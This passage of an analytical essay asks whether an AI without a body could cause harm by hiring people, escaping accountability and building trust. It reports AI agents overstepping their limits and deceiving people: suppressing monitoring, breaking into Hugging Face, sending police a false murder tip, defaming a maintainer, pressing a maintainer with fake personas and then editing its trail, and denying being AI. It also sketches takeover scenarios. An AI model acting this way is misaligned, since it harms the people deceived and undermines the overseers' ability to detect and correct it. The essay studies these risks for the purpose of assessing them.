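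Epoch AI prefers the higher elasticity partly because of what happened in the pandemic. About a third of American workers began working from home in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9%, and much of that may have come from people who stopped working altogether. But nurses, lorry drivers and power-station engineers mostly kept going in to work. The pandemic showed that office workers can do their jobs from home, but it gives little evidence about how well an economy could replace the people who can't. Epoch AI acknowledges that many jobs may have been suitable for remote work all along, and argues that the gains would be large in that case too.

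Even the pessimistic estimate implies an enormous economic change, so an AI does not need a body to transform an economy. But the formula treats people as labour that goes wherever there is work. An AI with a harmful plan would need particular people to do particular things, and some of them might refuse.

### Paying people to run errands

AI agents, meaning AI systems that can take a series of actions on a computer, have already recruited people for physical tasks. In 2025, several agents in the AI Village, a project that gives language models computers and a shared group chat, decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people met in a San Francisco park on June 18 to hear it.

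AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how much help the agents needed to organize the event. One agent invented a budget and a mailing list of 93 people, and the group spent four days looking for the list. The project's staff eventually told the agents to stop looking for a venue and choose a park, and supplied someone to film the event. The agents did find their own host, Larissa Schiavo, who volunteered after one of them posted a request on Twitter.

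In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo says she went to the reading mainly out of curiosity, but also to set an example of people cooperating with AIs when little was at stake. The agents had found a willing person without paying anyone, but when they tried to order her a cheese pizza after the reading, they failed on several delivery websites because they had no credit card.

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire and pay people. Semafor reported that one agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid somebody to bring more. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects, and could use them to commit physical crimes. This is roughly right for a crime that looks like an errand, but the agent has those abilities only while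 the worker cooperates.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 job postings that were public on the site two weeks after it opened. About a third came through channels meant for software, though some of these may have come from people, and some software may have posted through the ordinary website. The typical job paid $25. Only 14 postings required someone to be at a particular place, and most of the rest were online chores such as following an Instagram account.

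Several of the jobs would worry a security officer. One, posted by a software account, was to deliver an item to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another was to find a particular individual in San Francisco and approach them in person. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used a software channel, so workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them.

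However, very little hiring seems to have taken place. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent figures, which imply that employers had filled either 0.8% or about 2.4% of the 12,049 places. A WIRED reporter who signed up for two days earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. When he hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers, an agent sent him ten messages in a day. By December 2026 RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, up from 539,000 in February. Many people are clearly willing to sign up, but it is much less clear whether an agent can get dependable work from them.

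The marketplace's owners can also catch abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging any job that asked workers to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 postings, 51 of which the researchers had already judged abusive. They tested the rules on the same crude postings that had shown them what abuse looked like, so a careful criminal would do better. Still, screening could stop some requests before any worker has to be suspicious. The earlier calculation about recruiting helpers left out screening, which would lower the AI's odds.

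AI agents have hired people for longer jobs with a company's backing. In San Francisco, an agent named Luna runs a shop called Andon Market, using a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease provided by its owners. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also made mistakes in their schedules and ordered far too much of some goods. People do the shop's physical work, and the two full-time workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, the company running the experiment, which guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

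### Hands-on skill as a barrier to misuse

Some physical tasks, such as delivering beer, take no training. But the harms that worry biosecurity experts involve laboratory work, which people usually learn by practising alongside someone experienced. If a language model could replace that teacher, it would remove one of the obstacles to making a biological weapon.

Active Site, a research organisation, tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone in a real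 laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use a language model. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

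The AI group did better on some smaller measures, including 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. On the core task with the highest success rate, which involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching them.

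Novices do much better with AI on work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies differed in more than whether they involved a laboratory, so they do not isolate the effect of hands-on skill. But they are a good reason not to treat a score on biology questions as a measure of what someone could make.

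The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated the novices, predicting 12% and 27%.

The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. But the trial may have understated what AI can do, because the models are now more than a year out of date and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), warns that it covers only one threat model, a novice using AI to do laboratory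 work they could not otherwise do. It provides no direct evidence on AI helping a team of experts to design something new.

The study also did not test an AI directing the work. The participants decided what to ask and when, as people do with a chatbot. An AI carrying out its own plan might watch through a camera and correct each mistake as it happened, or it might hire a trained technician instead of relying on novices.

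METR's author reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat in response to the result. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

### Delay and exposure

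These results weaken the sufficiency argument without refuting it. An AI that can do all remote work can probably get physical work done, but it has to accept delays, failures and witnesses, and reducing one usually increases another.

Suppose a plan includes a physical job as hard as the core tasks in the Active Site trial. Nine of the 153 participants finished those tasks, or about one in 17. An AI that hired novices one at a time, for eight weeks each, would wait more than two and a half years on average for one to succeed. If it hired 17 at once it might need only eight weeks, but then 17 people would know about the work. (This assumes that each novice has the same independent chance of success, and that the AI already has a laboratory.)

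A trained technician would need far fewer attempts than a novice, but would also be much more likely to recognise what the work was for. Most novices would not understand what they were making, and most would fail to make it. This trade-off protects against plans that depend on specialised laboratory work, but does little against plans made up of innocent-looking errands.

Robots could remove this protection gradually, well before they can run an economy without people. An AI could use a robot for one suspicious step and hire people for the ordinary ones, so it would no longer need the helper most likely to call the police. The robot's owner might still notice if someone was monitoring the robot.

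## Being held to account over time

A technician who becomes suspicious of an order can call the police, who can then look for the person who placed it and question them. If an AI placed the order, the police may find only an account name and a rented server.

People who work from home rarely pose this problem, because they have *persistent accountability*. Each of them is the same identifiable party over time, and others can trace, question and sanction that party. It has four parts:

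- a stable identity, so that whoever made a payment in March is recognisably the same party in September
- traceability, meaning that others can connect an act to the party who did it
- answerability, meaning that others can ask for reasons and check them
- exposure to sanction, meaning that the party can lose something it cares about, such as money, a job or freedom

A human bookkeeper has all four by default. The employer has a signed contract, a name and a bank account number. If money goes missing, the employer can see who approved the payment, call them, and sack or sue them. A court can send them to prison, and a bad reputation may follow them to their next job. These arrangements sometimes fail. North Korean programmers, for example, have taken remote jobs at American firms under stolen identities. But the arrangements are so familiar that there is no reason to state them in a definition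 based on remote workers.

### When the worker is a model

If the bookkeeper is an AI, its owner can copy it, wipe its memory, or replace it with a newer model under the same name.

| | Copied | Reset | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable identity | Many workers share one name | Same model, no memory of the act | Same name, different model |
| Traceability | Needs a log for each copy | Survives if the log does | Survives if the log gives the version |
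| Answerability | Other copies can only read the log | The model can only read the log | Needs access to the old model |
| Exposure to sanction | The other copies carry on | It doesn't remember the penalty | The culprit has already gone |

Traceability is the easiest to preserve with an AI, since software can record everything it does in more detail than any employer could record about a person. Answerability is harder to preserve, because a model that has lost its memory can still offer a plausible reason for a payment but has to infer it from the log, as an outsider would. However, a developer can put the same model back in the same situation a thousand times and watch what it does, which no employer can do with a bookkeeper.

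Sanctions also work differently for models. Retraining a model can correct every copy at once, whereas sacking one dishonest bookkeeper does nothing to the others. But the threat of retraining deters a model only if it tries to avoid being retrained, and it could do that just as well by hiding a theft as by not stealing.

Accountability does not require a single continuous mind. A company can replace all its employees and still owe its debts, because it has a registered name, records and assets. People could set up something similar for AIs, and some of the proposals below are attempts to do so.

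### Why a skill test can't detect it

An accounting firm could run one copy of the AI bookkeeper, log its actions and carry insurance, while an identical copy runs on a server that somebody rented with a stolen card. Both copies would get the same score on every test of bookkeeping, but only the firm's clients would know whom to sue over a fake invoice.

So persistent accountability is mostly not an ability, and a harder benchmark would not show whether a system has it. Some skills do contribute, such as remembering a decision for months and explaining it clearly. Escaping accountability also takes skill. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Risk assessors can and should test for this ability.

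### Weaker deterrence

A rational thief compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a human bookkeeper could steal $10,000, with a 50% chance of discovery and a penalty worth $200,000 in lost earnings and freedom. The expected penalty is $100,000, ten times the gain. An AI may be just as likely to get caught, but its penalty is close to zero unless it has something to lose.

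The usual proposal for holding an AI to account is to punish whoever runs it, so that they have a reason to control it. This works only if people can find that person, and in February 2026 a volunteer programmer could not find out who was running an AI.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library that has about 130 million downloads a month, according to his account on Longterm Wiki. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library, and Shambaugh turned it down. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on the code-sharing site GitHub and that nobody had claimed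 responsibility.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. He called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent had its own accounts and that he had switched it between several AI models. He apologised and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication.

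The agent had a stable name and a public record of everything it had posted, and it answered people, but Shambaugh had no one to sanction. A human who writes an anonymous attack has decided to write it and knows that somebody may unmask them. If the operator's account is true, no person decided to write this one. Changing models also made it harder to hold a developer responsible, since each company's model may have produced only part of the agent's conduct.

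A company running its own model is much easier to find, but it still has to notice what the model did. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent and perform tasks on random web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip that began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone who matched the description of the suspect, although the page contained no such description.

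Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model left the name and contact fields blank, which the form allowed. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

Pennsylvania law makes it a crime to pretend to give police information about an offence when you know you have none. A person who sent this tip would have risked prosecution, whereas the most that could happen to the model was some retraining.

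CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on October 7. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The delay was nearer to three months. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28. If so, the tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police.

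The log contained everything needed to trace the tip, but nobody had read it. Nobody can read everything by hand when a model repeats each test task hundreds or thousands of times. Anthropic has since built software to detect and block such behaviour, and says the software stopped every case the company described. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so they show little about how the software would handle a new one.

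Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal, which seems fair. But a model with harmful goals could do a lot of damage in 72 days.

### Jobs that need somebody answerable

A lack of accountability also keeps AIs out of positions where they could do damage. Investors want an auditor who will suffer if the accounts turn out to be false, and patients want a surgeon who can lose their licence, so an AI might not get either job even if it could do the work better than a human.

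Matplotlib had a rule of this kind, which required a human who understood each new piece of code to take responsibility for it. The agent, MJ Rathbun, had nobody to do this. Its proposed change may have been good, but a malicious change to such a widely used library could reach a huge number of computers. Protecting those computers matters far more than protecting a maintainer's reputation. The agent had little to lose, which left it free to insult Shambaugh but was also largely why it could not change his code.

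Such rules are weaker than they look, because an AI may still do the work of a job whose title it can't hold. If an accountant signs two hundred sets of AI-prepared books a day, the AI is effectively making the decisions and the accountant is there to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

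Some institutions also deliberately accept anonymous contributions. The Philadelphia form lets people leave their names out, presumably because murder witnesses may be frightened. Requiring a person to answer for each tip would have stopped Haiku 4.5's tip, but also some of the true ones.

The effect of this missing accountability on risk therefore depends on the threat model. Being unaccountable hinders an AI that needs people to appoint it to a role, but not one that plans to break into a computer network. The latter would also face milder consequences if caught than a human hacker would.

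### Identifying agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes one remedy, which is to attach an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information that might include its safety certifications, past incidents and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Identifying the instance rather than the model matters because thousands of copies may be running at once.

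An agent's identifier does not show that anybody authorised its actions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show this. The scheme extends the protocols behind "sign in with Google" buttons and uses three digital credentials. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third, which the user issues, states what the agent may do on the user's behalf. A website can check all three before it accepts a payment or a form, and can keep a record.

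With such a system, Shambaugh could have found out who was behind MJ Rathbun, or at least asked GitHub to find out. It would have helped less in Philadelphia, because Anthropic already knew whose agent it was and the agent's instructions did not forbid the submission. If someone had checked the spam folder, a label on the form might have let the police contact the company in July.

Identifiers also work only if websites require them. An agent without one can pose as a human unless the site makes humans prove who they are, which would end anonymous tips. An agent can also steal credentials, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A stolen credential is in one respect worse than none, because it points investigators to the wrong party. Identifiers would be most useful for catching careless operators and less useful against an AI that is trying to hide,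 which is the case that worries people like Karnofsky.

### Suing the developer

Courts can also hold the developer accountable, whatever the AI is. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The suit makes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta does not need to show what the agents intended. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has published reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

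A developer has a fixed address, records, money and the power to retrain the model, all of which its agents lack. A large enough penalty can therefore change what the developer does next. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of those counted as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger total, but the more serious threats are probably Bonta's requests that a judge order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

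Personal liability is another way to make a penalty hurt. In a separate case about harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

The developer usually holds the evidence needed to establish liability. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and the complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. Anthropic found and disclosed the Philadelphia tip itself. If disclosure leads to lawsuits, a company has a reason to look less hard for incidents. A duty to report would help. The White House told AI companies in October that notifying it of security incidents and fixing them was "not optional", according to the Axios report that Slashdot quotes.

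Lawsuits also come after the harm. That is tolerable when a company is hacked, because it can collect damages, but no developer could pay for the losses from a pandemic. And if an AI has copied itself out of its developer's reach, fining the developer will not bring it back under control.

### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their reason is human safety rather than the welfare of AIs.

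Salib and Goldstein start with an AI whose goals conflict with ours. People would like to switch it off or retrain it, and it would like to prevent them. Each side knows this, so each does best by striking first, even though both would prefer peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think protecting AIs from cruelty would not change it much, but trade might. If an AI can do a small job for payment and keep the money, both sides gain and can trade again. Eventually the future trade is worth more than a war. An AI with property would also have something a court could take away.

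The standard model of repeated dealings shows how much this depends on a stable identity. Let *R* be what a party gains from each honest deal and *T* what it gains from cheating once. After that the other side never trusts it again, and it gets only *P* each time. If *δ* is the chance that the same two parties will meet for another deal, honesty pays when

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

If *R* is 3, *T* is 5 and *P* is 1 (invented values), honesty is the better choice when the chance of another deal is at least 50%. The chance would fall below that if a developer usually wiped or replaced its models between deals. If cheating means seizing power and *T* is 100, the chance has to be at least about 98% for honesty to remain the better choice.

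Salib and Goldstein's AIs would need a stable identity before the incentives could work, and somebody would have to decide whether an account belongs to one copy, to all of them or to the next version of the model. An AI that cares about a goal rather than its own survival might accept a successor inheriting the account if it shared that goal. The incentives also require trade to stay worthwhile for the AIs. Once they can do everything better and more cheaply than people, they may have little to gain from dealing with us, and that is when a conflict would be most dangerous.

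Other critics object to giving AIs rights at all. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told The Guardian in December 2025 that it would be a huge mistake, because people might not be allowed to shut AIs down. Contract and property rights do not themselves forbid a shutdown, but an AI has little reason to save money if its developer can delete it tomorrow, so there would be pressure to add some protection against deletion. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that legal personhood for machines could let people use the machines to avoid liability. A company could put its riskiest work in the name of an AI that owns almost nothing, and leave the victims to sue the AI.

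The proposal would also let AIs do directly some things that Karnofsky's AIs could do only through human allies. For example, an AI that can sign a lease and own a server does not need to do either through an ally who might go to the police.

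## Building trust with people

An ally who trusts an AI is less likely to go to the police, and a colleague who trusts it is less likely to check its work. The AI bookkeeper that needs a second signature on every payment could talk a colleague into approving an unusual but genuine invoice, or lie to get a fake one approved. It could also submit correct invoices for a year, until the colleague signs them without checking.

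*Persuasion* changes someone's belief on one occasion. *Deception* causes a false belief. *Trust-building* means getting people to rely on you over repeated dealings, and every dealing can be honest until the last, when you cheat them.

Trust would change the earlier calculation, in which the AI had a 15% chance of recruiting twenty strangers before anybody reported it. Suppose the AI first spent months getting to know each person before asking for help, and that half then agreed and only one in 500 reported it. With these figures, which are invented like the earlier ones, the chance rises to 92%, but recruitment takes months longer.

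The remote-worker definition includes trust-building, because people often do it from home. Account managers keep clients for years through messages and video calls, and some therapists never meet their patients in person. Trust itself is not an ability, since other people grant it and can withdraw it.

Few tests measure how well an AI can build trust with people. A realistic test takes weeks and needs real people, who may become attached to the AI or lose money to it. Benchmarks of remote work generally exclude projects that need contact with a client, and Anthropic's 2025 capability thresholds leave out persuasion. The best evidence that a remote worker can do great harm by patiently building trust comes from a case where the worker was presumably human.

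### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing data, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to the project's mailing list.

In the spring of 2022, other accounts with almost no history started complaining on the list that updates were too slow and that the project needed another maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many people who have since studied the messages suspect that whoever controlled Jia Tan also controlled those accounts.

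By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code without asking Collin, and soon began publishing new versions. A version released in February 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let its makers into a huge number of computers. Jia Tan then pressed the organisations that distribute Linux to adopt it quickly. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor in March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. The backdoor had not yet reached most of the Linux versions that companies rely on.

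Every step of the social operation was remote work. Collin knew Jia Tan only through messages and code, and the project didn't require proof of identity. About 28 months passed between the first contribution and the backdoor, and for nearly all of that time Jia Tan seems to have been a good colleague who made hundreds of useful contributions. A monitor looking for harmful acts would have had almost nothing to report until the end.

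This kind of campaign might take an AI much less effort than it would take a person. Current models are best at useful programming, and copies could work patiently on many projects at once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a hundred attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, though, because once one was discovered, maintainers of other projects would start looking for contributors who behaved the same way.

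The AI would also have to stay consistent for more than two years, during which its developer would probably replace the model several times. That may matter less than it seems, because a new model could take over the account if it had the old messages and notes. Collin trusted an account with a good record, and several people could have taken turns using it without his knowing.

A test as long as the XZ operation would be almost useless to a developer, because it would finish long after the model had gone out of use. Researchers therefore have to study much shorter relationships.

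### A week with a false friend

In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend or court someone online, often for months, and then steer them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to take part. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust. They then passed each victim to senior staff, who took the money. So a victim's trust could carry over from one worker to another, as long as the messages kept coming from the same invented person.

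The researchers then simulated the trust-building stage. As part of a study of online relationships, they asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were human. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, and the researchers limited them to platonic conversation. The human partners came from the lead author's university and had six hours of training. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries. Language models normally reply at once in flawless paragraphs and wait for the other person to speak first, so the researchers wrote software that delayed replies, added typing mistakes, broke up long messages and sometimes restarted a conversation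 that had gone quiet. The software also gave the model a summary of the previous days each morning.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also gave the agent higher overall scores on standard trust questionnaires (p = 0.007). They had sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described it as "a very good listener", and another called its company "almost addictive".

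The result for the app is less certain than it looks. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. With any other overlap, the figure would be at least 7%. The partners also recommended different apps, and some people may simply have found the agent's productivity tool more useful than the human's puzzle game.

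The questionnaires are better evidence, but the agent's clearest lead was in emotional trust and in how connected people felt. Its lead on reliability, or whether people thought they could depend on their partner, could more easily be chance (p = 0.076). Reliability may matter more to a risk assessor, because Collin had to think the work would get done before he handed over the code, but he didn't have to feel close to Jia Tan.

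A week is also very short, and the researchers had told the volunteers to keep talking, whereas in a real fraud most targets never answer the first message. But the models were already old by the standards of late 2026, and people accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" when the agent made bad mistakes, like forgetting one person's name and introducing itself to somebody twice. Gressel and colleagues point out that professional scammers would probably have done better than the university's staff. The stakes in a real fraud would also have been much higher than an app.

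Software filters had the same difficulty that a monitor would have had with Jia Tan, since a message asking how somebody's day went is harmless on its own. The researchers generated 250 week-long conversations showing the early stages of romance-baiting and ran them through moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. None of the tools correctly identified any of the conversations, and the few they flagged were false alarms over innocent remarks. Meta's tool had flagged nearly all of a set of tax scams, which tend to contain threats.

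The fraudsters had automated only part of the process. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. They said the main obstacle to automating more was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper. The gangs also kept their most skilled people for the stage when victims hand over money, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

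### What a single conversation can do

There is far more evidence about persuasion than about building trust, because researchers can measure persuasion in an afternoon. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model trying to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

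When told simply to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added only about 0.4 points. The models may therefore have been doing something quite different from building a relationship, which usually depends heavily on knowing the other person.

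When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion from talking to GPT-4o remained. A lasting change in opinion does not imply lasting trust, since someone may believe an argument about housing for years without wanting to hear from the person who made it. The researchers measured what participants thought about the issue and did not ask them to rely on the model for anything else.

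In a later experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another part of the study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

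The debaters lost mainly because AI could write so much so quickly. It sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while they needed a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A contributor to a software project gains little from this speed. Jia Tan had to wait for Collin to read each change, and too many messages might have put Collin off.

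The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, and found that AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to AI about Save the Children were no more generous than the others with a new bonus about four and a half months later. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. All the persuaders were strangers to their audience, and AI's advantage may not hold against somebody the audience already knows.

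Success in a single conversation may even depend on habits that damage trust later. In the 2025 study, 19% of the models' claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The inaccuracies did little to reduce the models' success during the conversation. In the 2026 study, participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims.

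The longer a relationship lasts, the more chances people have to notice an AI's false claims. Suppose 19% of its claims are false and a client checks one a week, chosen at random. The chance that the client finds nothing wrong in ten weeks is 0.81<sup>10</sup>, or about 12%. This exaggerates the difficulty of keeping the client's trust, since an AI trying to do so could be more careful, and people forgive some mistakes. But a high persuasion score is little evidence that the AI would be careful for that long.

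An AI could be a mediocre debater and still earn a great deal of trust by doing good work on time. A risk assessor who tests only for persuasion would miss such an AI.

### An attempt to rush a maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, unintentionally gave several AI agents the chance to try something like the XZ operation. AISI was testing the agents' ability to break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, one agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub.

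The agent researched the project's maintainers, then used accounts for several people it had invented to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

The fake accounts made by AISI's agent resemble those that complained to Collin, but the accounts in the XZ case were supporting a contributor who already had a record of useful work. AISI's agent had no such record, so its invented people were vouching for a stranger, and the whole episode lasted days. The test is therefore evidence of deception and social pressure, but hardly any evidence about trust-building. The agent's failure is not very reassuring, because the agent was trying to finish a task and had no reason to be patient.

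The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by legitimate means. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

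The agent may also have thought that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often did think this, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people, which is a problem of propensity rather than skill.

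AISI credits human judgment and caution about AI-generated code with preventing the worst outcomes, but warns that in several cases they were only narrowly avoided. Some argue that because people are this cautious, AI will struggle to win their trust at all.

### When people know it is a machine

Many people dislike dealing with machines, and treat a machine differently once they know it is one. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues reported a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either a person or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as experienced workers when customers did not know it was a chatbot, but purchases fell by about 80% when it identified itself at the start of the call.

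People also seem to value sympathy less when it comes from a machine. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, cite an experiment with 385 adults in which a machine-like style made a language model seem more distant, and they recommend this style as a safeguard against emotional dependence.

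If this reaction is strong and lasting, a system that discloses that it is an AI may never earn the trust that Jia Tan did, however well it does the rest of the job. Matplotlib's maintainers went further and required a human to take responsibility for new code.

The evidence is mixed, however. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that labelling political messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which 320 people played trust games. When participants had no other information, they were nearly five times as likely to trust suggestions from a language model as suggestions from humans. The customers in Luo's study also took their calls before most people had used a capable chatbot.

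These results may differ because people care about the source more in some dealings than in others. A fact about housing policy is equally useful whoever supplies it, but sympathy may lose much of its value if nobody feels it. If that is right, telling people they are dealing with an AI would weaken an AI posing as a friend more than one giving advice or fixing software. Nobody seems to have tested this over months.

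Disclosure also doesn't protect people from an AI that hides what it is. Gressel and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pass as human, then asked them five versions of the question "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers was an admission. During the week-long study, one volunteer became suspicious because the agent was so kind, asked whether it was using AI, and believed its denial. Identification that doesn't depend on what the AI says would help more than a rule that it must answer honestly.

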